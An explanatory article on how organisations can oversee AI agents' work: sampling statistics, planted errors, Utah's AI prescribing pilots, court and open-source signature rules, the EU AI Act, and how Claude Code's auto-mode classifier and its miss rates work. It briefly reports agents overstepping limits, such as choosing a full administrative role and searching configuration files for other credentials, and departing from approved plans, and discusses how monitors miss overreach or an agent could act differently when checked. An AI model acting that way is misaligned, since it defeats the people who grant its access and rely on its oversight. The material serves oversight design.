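If tired reviewers check all 1,000 items and catch only 30% of the 20 faults, they stop 6, while careful review of the sample stops about 3. Exhaustive review takes about five times the effort, if each check takes the same time, but it stops nearly twice as many faults.

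With these settings, reviewing a sample stops more faults than reviewing everything only if full review catches less than 16% of them. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and only about 5% late in one. If people like them had checked a sample and stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have stopped about 2% of all faults, less than the 5% that tired testers stopped by checking everything.

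Random sampling therefore seldom stops more faults than exhaustive review, but it's much better for estimating how common they are. The careful sample finds faults in 1.6% of the items checked, fairly close to the true 2%, while the tired reviewers find them in 0.6%. A manager relying on the tired reviewers would think the agents were more than three times as reliable as they are. But the sample still lets 84% of faults through, so something else has to stop them, such as automated tests or limits on what agents can do.

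The measurement is only fair if nobody can influence which items people check. Checking every tenth pull request is easy to organise, but developers can keep count and may take extra care over the tenth. Giving each pull request a one-in-ten chance of review avoids this.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a team has checked everything for several weeks after an incident and found no faults. The team can judge how much this shows with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If n careful checks find no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n.

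The reasoning is the same as in the earlier estimate of how long emergency review should last. If a share p of items is faulty, the probability that n checks find no faults is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

Fifty clean checks lower the bound only to 6%, which is three times the fault rate in the example above. Leaving full checking at i = 50 is therefore weak evidence that the agents are reliable. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean checks, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

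An organisation that wants to end an emergency rule should first decide what fault rate it can tolerate, because this determines how many checks it needs. For a rate of 0.1%, a team that reviews 1,000 agent actions a day needs three days without finding a fault. A team with 50 pull requests a day needs 60 working days if it checks them all, or 600 if it checks one in ten, by which time it will probably be using different agents.

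The team also has to count every item it has checked, including the faulty ones. If it keeps checking until it gets 50 clean items in a row, it will eventually succeed even with poor agents. When 5% of items are faulty, this takes about 240 items on average. Applying the rule of three to only the last 50 would make the agents look better than they are. The upper bound on the fault rate is about 4.7/n if the team found one fault in n checks, and about 6.3/n if it found two. The team can reasonably start a new count once it has actually fixed the cause of the earlier faults.

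Missed faults make the bound too low. If reviewers catch only a share c of faults, the bound should be

3 / (n × c)

After 3,000 checks with no faults found, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the fault rate at 0.1%, assuming reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only 30% of faults, the correct limit is 0.33%, and if they catch 5%, it is 2%. The record is the same in every case, with 3,000 approvals and no faults found.

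An end date is useful because it forces managers to make a decision, but how much evidence they have by then depends on how many pull requests were reviewed. A 90-day rule like Amazon's would cover about 3,200 pull requests in a team that handles 50 each working day. If reviewers who catch 60% of faults found none, the fault rate is probably below one in 640. With the same rule and result, a team that handles five a day could conclude only that its fault rate is probably below one in 64.

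### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

All these calculations depend on the catch rate, which a team can estimate by planting errors. If it plants 50 over a few months and reviewers catch 30, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. If they also stopped 12 real faults in that time, there were probably about 20 in total, of which about 8 got through. This assumes that the real faults were as easy to spot as the planted ones. Fifty errors are enough for a rough estimate of the whole team's catch rate, but a company that planted five per person would learn very little about each reviewer.

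Airports have done this on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. Many countries require these systems. They give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and counteract the prevalence effect by showing them threats more often. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the inserted images get extra training and must pass a test before they return to work.

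At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies found rates of 80% to 90%. These rates are far above those in most of the code review experiments. The comparison favors the screeners, because they look for a few known kinds of object, but it shows that catch rates can be high in routine work with regular testing.

Part of that 88% may come from images that look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible situation. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide one, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images with the threat in a bag.

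The effect of this is limited, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to average 88%. A more serious possibility is that screeners learn to look for signs of a fake rather than for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs better images.

A planted bug could stand out in a similar way, especially if someone inserted it by hand into an agent's tidy code. Real faults that earlier reviewers missed would make better test material. They would also reduce the temptation to plant only the mistakes managers already expect, though they can't represent a kind of fault nobody has noticed yet.

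Another problem with code is that a planted bug could pass review and reach customers, whereas a gun projected onto an X-ray image disappears when the screener moves on. The software has to block the merge until someone has removed the bug, which takes some engineering. Planting tests in permission prompts is easier, because a company can replace the text of a prompt without changing the command that runs, as in Anthropic's experiment.

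Planted errors also take up reviewers' time and can damage their trust, especially if managers use the results to punish people. Because planting makes faults more common, reviewers may also catch a larger share of them. This helps while planting continues, but the measured catch rate may be too high once it stops.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began testing a switching rule on an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The company Nolla Health runs the system under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax rules for a limited time so companies can try out AI products. The AI can prescribe only approved creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe.

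According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
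| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation (a handover to a person) |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, also has two physicians and a monthly sample of at least 10%.

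The first stage of Utah's pilot lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event at any time returns the pilot to full physician review.

This improves on a rule that expires, but the samples are small. Suppose the test is agreement on at least 95 of the first 100 cases. A system that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of passing. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, and a system at exactly 96% has about a 21% chance of failing. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events at 0.6%, provided every one is detected.

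A physician's agreement also doesn't show that the AI is right, since physicians disagree with one another and a busy one may approve a poor recommendation. To account for disagreement among reviewers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. Planting a few unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage would help show whether physicians are approving poor recommendations.

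Utah's other pilots use different thresholds. The company Legion's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling begins only after both thresholds are met. These 1,250 reviews provide considerably stronger evidence than 100 patients can, although renewing a prescription is easier than starting one.

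A pilot can also stay under full review for a long time. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for many common medicines, was still in its first phase when it published five months of results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

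Nolla's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also lasts only twelve months, though the office can extend its pilots up to twice, by a year each time. If nobody acts, the permission ends and the ordinary prescribing rules apply again. An end date on an emergency review rule has the opposite effect, since the strict review ends if nobody acts. An organisation should choose between these defaults deliberately. It can let review of an internal dashboard lapse, but for an agent that handles customer data, it would be safer to keep the strict rule until someone presents evidence for relaxing it.

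The Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about supervision in the prescribing pilots, and the office says it has met the board to address them. Nolla's pilot hasn't yet run long enough to show whether its switching rule works. But acne creams are a sensible place to try such a rule, because most mistakes will do little harm and a patient can stop using the cream.

### Clustered errors

Dodge assumed a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this to mean that every item has the same probability of being defective, independent of the other items. Agents are unlikely to meet either condition.

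AI agents' errors probably come in clusters, because copies of one model given the same misleading instruction will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a team checks 300 items and finds no errors, which would normally put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. If the items came in groups of ten from the same task, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 checks give only about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 5%. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a company would have to estimate the real figure from faults in its own agents' work.

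Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the share of faulty items that get through when the process is not in statistical control, but the limit is higher. With i = 50 and f = 0.1, it rises from about 2.2% to 15%. In the worst case, the process produces 50 sound items, which ends full checking, and then only faulty ones until a check finds one. On average, the check finds the tenth faulty item, so 9 faulty items get through for every 60 produced.

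Hryniewicz reports that critics have called this case unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. That criticism is fair for a machine that makes bolts, but less convincing for an agent that might be able to tell when people are checking everything. Still, ordinary clustering should do much less damage than this case.

When faults cluster, finding one also suggests there may be others in the same task. The team can then go back over that task's unchecked items instead of only checking future ones. In a similar variant of Dodge's plan, inspectors divide production into segments, check one item from each, and inspect the whole segment if that item is faulty.

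### New model versions

A new model version can suddenly change the fault rate. Suppose a team checks one item in ten and catches 80% of the faults in the items it checks. If an update raises the fault rate from 2% to 10%, another 125 items will go by, on average, before a check catches a fault, and about a dozen faulty items will have got through by then. If the team returns to full checking when it installs the update, it will catch 80% of the faults from the start.

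The old record is still useful, since a new version may resemble the previous one, but it no longer supports a bound like 0.1%. New tools, wider permissions or a different kind of work can have the same effect. Utah changed Doctronic's agreement, apparently for a similar reason. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so a good record with one group no longer counts toward another.

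Restarting full checking after every update takes a lot of work if updates arrive monthly, and teams that need 60 working days to collect enough evidence may never finish. Those teams can still use a sample to detect when quality gets much worse, but not to show that serious faults are rare.

### A single irreversible act

A switching rule restores full checking only after a failure, so it's least useful when the first failure is a disaster. If an agent tries to delete a customer database while people are checking one action in ten, and they catch 80% of the bad actions they check, they have an 8% chance of stopping it.

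A long clean record doesn't solve this. After 3,000 careful checks without a fault, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.1%, or one a day if an organisation's agents take 1,000 actions daily. An organisation therefore needs to sort actions by how much damage they could do before sampling, and take the ones it couldn't undo out of the sampling plan. For the database, that could mean giving the agent a login that can't delete it, or keeping a backup the agent can't reach.

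## When a person must sign, whatever the catch rate

Some rules don't allow a team to review only a sample of its agents' work. Many courts and open-source projects require a person to vouch for every item. They would probably keep doing so even if those people caught few mistakes, because they also want to know who will answer for a mistake.

Human review can detect errors, and it can also settle in advance who is responsible for a failure, meaning who must explain it, pay for it or accept the punishment. The catch rate measures only how well review detects errors, and a reviewer who catches none can still take responsibility by signing.

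In 2023, a New York lawyer named Peter LoDuca signed a court filing in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His colleague Steven Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT, which had invented several of the cases cited in the filing. LoDuca signed without reading the cases, and Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them. The signature didn't catch the errors, but the judge knew from it whom to question, and he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

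Lawyers still file AI-generated citations without verifying them. In *Capital Standard*, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal had to decide how to sanction a lawyer who had done this in appeal briefs. Florida already treated a signature on an appeal filing as a promise that the filing was accurate, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw.

Signing may also make people read more carefully, since they know they will have to answer for anything they miss. Laboratory studies of people who knew someone was watching them suggest this effect is real but small.

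### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The category probably covers an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that fixes bugs in an online shop.

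The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

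These are abilities, and the general rule does not require a person to check every output. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", so they may decide not to. The article also has a separate rule that people must verify each result from one kind of system. That rule would be largely redundant if the general rule already required such checks.

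A court could still read the general rule more strictly. An overseer who sees only weekly totals would never learn that a job applicant had been unfairly rejected, and so could not reverse the decision. An employer might therefore need to flag doubtful cases or let applicants appeal, but that is much less work than reading every application.

The separate rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Whoever uses the system can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. That exception could be large, because police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems.

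The word "separately" is well chosen, because double-checking achieved little when one nurse told the other what answer to expect. But the recital allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and neither text explicitly bars the second person from knowing what the first decided.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it defines as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy because complacency affects experts too. The article also sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* discusses compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course on automation bias, even if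 those staff catch only one error in ten.

None of this applies yet. The requirements for most high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a law postponing them, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

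### Courts that require someone to vouch for each filing

American courts go further than Article 14 by requiring a person to take responsibility for every document. The courts disagree about whether that person must also say anything about AI.

In January 2026, a Florida circuit court began requiring anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose it. The filer also had to certify that they had "independently reviewed and verified" the facts and citations and accepted "full responsibility" for the contents. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* quotes the certificate, which covers both checking the filing and taking responsibility for it in one sentence.

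The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), replaced such local rules with a statewide one on 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing, whether or not they used AI, now promises that they have read it and that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Florida's state courts can no longer require separate AI certificates.

The signer promises that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the promise about citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who checks 40 citations carefully and misses one fake has therefore broken that promise. The court must hear the lawyer before punishing them, and it can decide not to punish an honest mistake.

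In April, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) ordered everyone who appears before her to certify on each filing either that they used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed all AI-drafted language, including any that someone later edited. The reviewer can be "the filer or another human", so a junior colleague can check the language, but the filer remains answerable for it. Yeary (2026) lists judges in New York, Pennsylvania and California with similar requirements.

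The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) reminds people that they are responsible for checking everything AI helped them write. It reserves the right to demand a sworn statement but doesn't require a routine certificate. Many lawyers would prefer this approach. When the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certificate of human review in 2023, many commenters called it unnecessary, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*. The court dropped the idea in 2024.

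It is practical for courts to require a signature on every filing because a lawyer files relatively few documents, and anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. Someone who has to sign 50 agent-written pull requests a day has a much harder job.

### Open-source projects

Contributors to the Linux kernel have long had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change. The line certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy prohibits agents from adding this line because only a person can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must also review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for the change.

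For part of 2026, Linux also asked contributors to label changes that AI had helped with. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the label, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the label, and others deliberately left it out. In October, a developer proposed dropping the label, and by early November it was gone from the policy.

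Linux and the Supreme Court of Florida both stopped asking whether AI was involved, since they couldn't check, and relied instead on a signature they can see on every item.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, still asks contributors to label work with substantial AI-generated content. They must also read all of that content before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. Asking questions is a useful test, because someone who signed without reading will struggle to explain the change. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains certain build files.

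LLVM's main reason for the rule is to protect its maintainers' time. It calls a contribution "extractive" if it is worth less to the project than the time spent reviewing it. Maintainers can't easily tell whether contributors have read everything they submit. If contributors have, the rule also limits output, because someone running fifty agents can submit only as much as they can read.

Some projects avoid the problem by refusing AI-generated work. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such policies, listed 22 in November 2026, including those of the browser engine Servo and the photo manager immich. These bans are hard to enforce for the same reason the Linux label failed.

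### The argument for a signature on every action

The case for making a person approve everything an agent does, even if they catch little, has three premises:

1. When an agent does harm, someone must answer for it.
2. Only a person can answer.
3. A person can answer for an action only if they approved it.

If all three are true, a person must approve every action that could do harm.

Almost everyone would agree that someone must answer for harm, at least by explaining it and compensating the victim. An agent can't pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison, but a company can do the first two, so the "person" who answers needn't be an individual employee.

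In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a chatbot answer that no employee had approved. The chatbot, on the airline's website, had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812.

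People also routinely answer for work they haven't inspected or approved. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff negligently cause while doing their jobs, even if no manager knew what the staff were doing. Since 2002, the chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' financial reports. They can't check every transaction, so they also take responsibility for the controls meant to catch errors. Utah's prescribing pilot is designed to let an AI issue some prescriptions without a physician's approval.

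A defender could reply that paying for a mistake is different from deserving blame for it. If a delivery driver runs a red light, the company pays, but the driver is to blame. The manager is to blame only for bad hiring, training or supervision. When an agent deletes a database, no person has the driver's role, so nobody is to blame unless someone approved the deletion.

That is true, but it may not matter much, because someone chose to give the agent a login that could delete the database, and that person can answer for the choice. Blaming them is also more useful than blaming the person who approved the command, who can only promise to be more careful, because they can change the login.

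The premise is more convincing for decisions that judge a person, such as refusing parole or disability benefits. The applicant may reasonably expect someone to consider their case, even if software would make fewer mistakes. A signature from someone who didn't read the file doesn't meet that expectation. This reason for requiring a signature does depend on the reviewer's attention, and reviewers who approve nearly every planted error probably aren't giving applicants the consideration they are owed.

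### Taking the blame without having control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection to nominal human oversight in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers.

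One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

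A 2018 crash partly fits the same pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, so she wasn't just a scapegoat. But Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and federal investigators criticised it for doing too little about automation complacency.

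People who sign for agents' work are in a similar position. Suppose an engineer has to approve 50 pull requests a day, 2% of them are faulty, and the engineer catches 60% of the faults, which is near the top of the realistic range. Over a 250-day working year, the engineer will approve about 100 faulty changes. If one of them causes a disaster, the engineer's name will be on the approval, and people looking back will probably think the fault was obvious.

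The usual reply is that an organisation can match responsibility to control. A signer should answer for a missed fault only if they had enough time to find it, enough information to recognise it and the authority to refuse. The engineer with 50 pull requests has less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day, so the manager who set that workload should answer for most of the faults the engineer misses. If a prompt didn't show which database a command would change, whoever designed the prompt is responsible.

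Governance specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say oversight depends on the overseer having "AI literacy, training and authority". The AI Act's two-person rule similarly requires competence, training and authority. Neither list includes time, which reviewers of agents' work are most likely to lack.

The reply is right in principle but will be hard to apply after an incident. The approval will be on record, but the signer's workload that day usually won't be, and the managers who set the workload may be the ones who assign the blame. An organisation can make this fairer by recording, with each approval, what the signer saw and how many other items they had to review that day. It also has to let people refuse to sign when they haven't had time to read, and accept the delay.

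If an organisation can't accept those delays, it shouldn't ask its engineers to sign for every item. The executive who decided to use the agents could sign for that decision instead, much as chief executives sign their companies' accounts.

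## Putting human attention where mistakes cost most

An organisation that can't have people read everything carefully can choose which actions deserve their time. Risk-based review means sorting an agent's actions by the harm they could do and giving each class its own safeguard. Three questions determine the class:

- Reversibility: can someone undo the action, and how quickly?
- Blast radius: how much could the action damage if it is wrong?
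- Uncertainty: how well can anyone predict what it will do?

A command's risk depends on where it runs as well as on its text. If nobody can tell whether a migration will change the test database or the production one, the safest course is to assume it will change production.

The cost test for review, p × c × H > r, shows why the classes should differ. Suppose a careful three-minute review costs $5 (r), 1% of actions of a certain kind are harmful (p), and the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones (c). Review is then worth its cost if a harmful action does more than about $830 of damage (H). A production migration easily passes that test, but an edit to a file that anyone can restore in a minute doesn't.

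### One agent's day

Suppose a coding agent takes 500 actions in a day, and its company sorts them like this:

| Class | Examples | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely in an isolated environment | Reading project files, editing code, running tests on sample data | 380 |
| Check automatically | Installing a package, fetching a web page, saving work to a shared branch | 100 |
| Ask a person | Changing the production database, publishing a release, emailing a customer | 15 |
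| Forbid | Deleting backups, sending passwords outside the company, turning off logs | 5 |

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request when the prompt showed its consequences. At that pace, reviewing all 500 actions takes 275 minutes. Spending three minutes on each of the 15 important actions takes 45 minutes, and checking a random 20 of the others at 33 seconds each adds 11, for a total of 56 minutes. This is about a fifth of the time needed to review everything, and it gives the reviewer more than five times as long for each important action.

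The split is an assumption, and real work may need more human decisions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. At that rate, a person would see 50 of the 500 actions, and the total would rise to 161 minutes.

Someone also has to build the system. If two engineers each spend a week on it, 80 hours in total, saving 219 minutes a day makes up for that time after about 22 working days. A company with one agent and a short project might reasonably keep approving actions by hand.

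### Limiting the damage

Isolation means running the agent where its mistakes can't affect anything valuable. Engineers give it a copy of the code and a test database, allow network connections only to a few approved addresses, and withhold all production passwords. The agent's work leaves this environment only as a pull request.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do when it needs to reach something outside. An agent that has to read bills should get a login that can only read bills. In one example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up that kind of access, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A narrow login therefore offers little protection if the agent can find a more powerful one in a nearby file.

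Isolation takes continuing work because engineers must configure each new capability. Anthropic notes that anything needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. People under pressure may then open up the environment one exception at a time.

Backups make some of the remaining damage reversible, provided the agent can't delete them. Engineers test a backup by restoring it to a separate system, checking that the records are complete and timing the process. Restoring an hourly backup can still lose up to an hour of data, and backups can't undo a password leak or unsend an email.

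Staged release limits the damage from faulty code that has passed review. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and normally 1% of them fail. It first sends 1% of orders to a new version of its software, where a fault makes 20% of orders fail. In 15 minutes, the new version handles 250 orders and 50 fail, instead of the usual two or three. The release system automatically sends all orders back to the old version. If the shop had released the change to everyone, about 5,000 orders would have failed in the same time.

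Automatic rollback works only for faults that the shop measures. If the new version charges tax on the wrong amount, every order may still go through, and the error could last for months. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 probably won't appear among the first 250. Some database changes can't be rolled back, so they belong in the class that a person approves.

### Approving a plan

A person can also approve a whole task instead of each step. The agent first explores without changing anything, then lists the files, commands and systems it intends to use and how it would undo each change. The person can edit the plan or reject it. If a plan replaces 30 approval prompts and takes five minutes to read, it saves about 11 minutes. It also shows the reviewer how the steps fit together.

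Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but agents can depart from a plan after it is approved. Software can enforce the plan by allowing only the systems and kinds of command it lists and requiring the person's approval for anything else. Without that enforcement, approving a plan doesn't restrict what the agent does, so its actions still need another safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two further aids for important decisions. The reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the recommendation is less likely to anchor their thinking. The agent can also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Both take extra time, so they suit a reviewer who makes 15 decisions a day much better than one who makes 500.

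### Proving that access rules hold

Rules that forbid actions can contain gaps. Suppose one rule lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send email outside the company. Each is reasonable, but together they let the agent leak the records. Testing might miss this, because an agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible sequences of five tool calls.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of a service called Greenlight in December 2026 to find such gaps. It uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

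1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent every tool and network destination, and the team chooses which to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from documents the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier actions.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and past actions a proposed rule would block, then accepts or changes it.
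5. A gateway or an isolated environment outside the agent enforces the rules on each tool call.

In the leak example, the software would either find a sequence of calls that reads a customer record and later sends it outside, or prove that the rules permit none. Such a proof is valuable because it covers every scenario that the rules and assumptions describe. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS as saying that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any, which is misleading because success in one scenario doesn't prove that the policy will hold in another.

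AWS already had a way to enforce rules outside the agent: a gateway that blocks everything by default, with exceptions written in Cedar, a policy language that people can read and software can analyse. AWS argues that this approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. That is a sensible aim, because a single review of a rule may cover thousands of agent actions.

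The proof depends on the information it starts from. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports several limits that the analyst Frank Dickson identified. If an identity check wrongly reports that a customer is verified, the proof doesn't detect the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. Checking one gateway doesn't show that the agent can't reach a different one. Some questions produce no conclusion.

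Dickson points out that you can show mathematically that a rulebook is consistent, but not that its rules are right. Some rules, such as a refund limit, are easy to state precisely, but a person still has to interpret vaguer ones, such as an instruction to use good judgement with an upset customer. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but there are no results yet on how well teams write the rules.

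### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI classifier to check actions that are too varied for fixed rules and too numerous for a person to review. These include most shell commands, web requests and actions outside the current project. File reads and edits to the project skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and people can inspect and reverse edits using the project's saved history.

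The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes tool output, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. But without this information, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

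In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, a fast first stage blocked anything suspicious, and a second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. The two stages produced this trade-off:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 85 to 4, but it also makes the classifier miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

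Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user asks for them. It always blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add its own absolute bans. To take a blocked action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After an ordinary block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the restriction. Auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available, the program stops. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. A handover therefore usually means the agent keeps trying something risky or the classifier keeps raising false alarms in the same situation. The requests that reach the person are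 much more likely to be bad than an ordinary prompt, which should make the bad ones easier to catch.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

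The separate test set makes this better evidence than a test on the attacks Anthropic had studied. As the company says, it doesn't establish a 7% miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious. Ordinary overreach may be harder to recognise, since the agent is trying to help and the action looks like a reasonable next step.

The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for production work and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro and another at the health technology company Garner Health want to approve anything the agent sends to another person. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their accounts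 are examples of how people can combine the safeguards and can't establish how often the combination works.

### What AI code reviewers add

AI reviewers can also examine finished code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to criticise code written by other models. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

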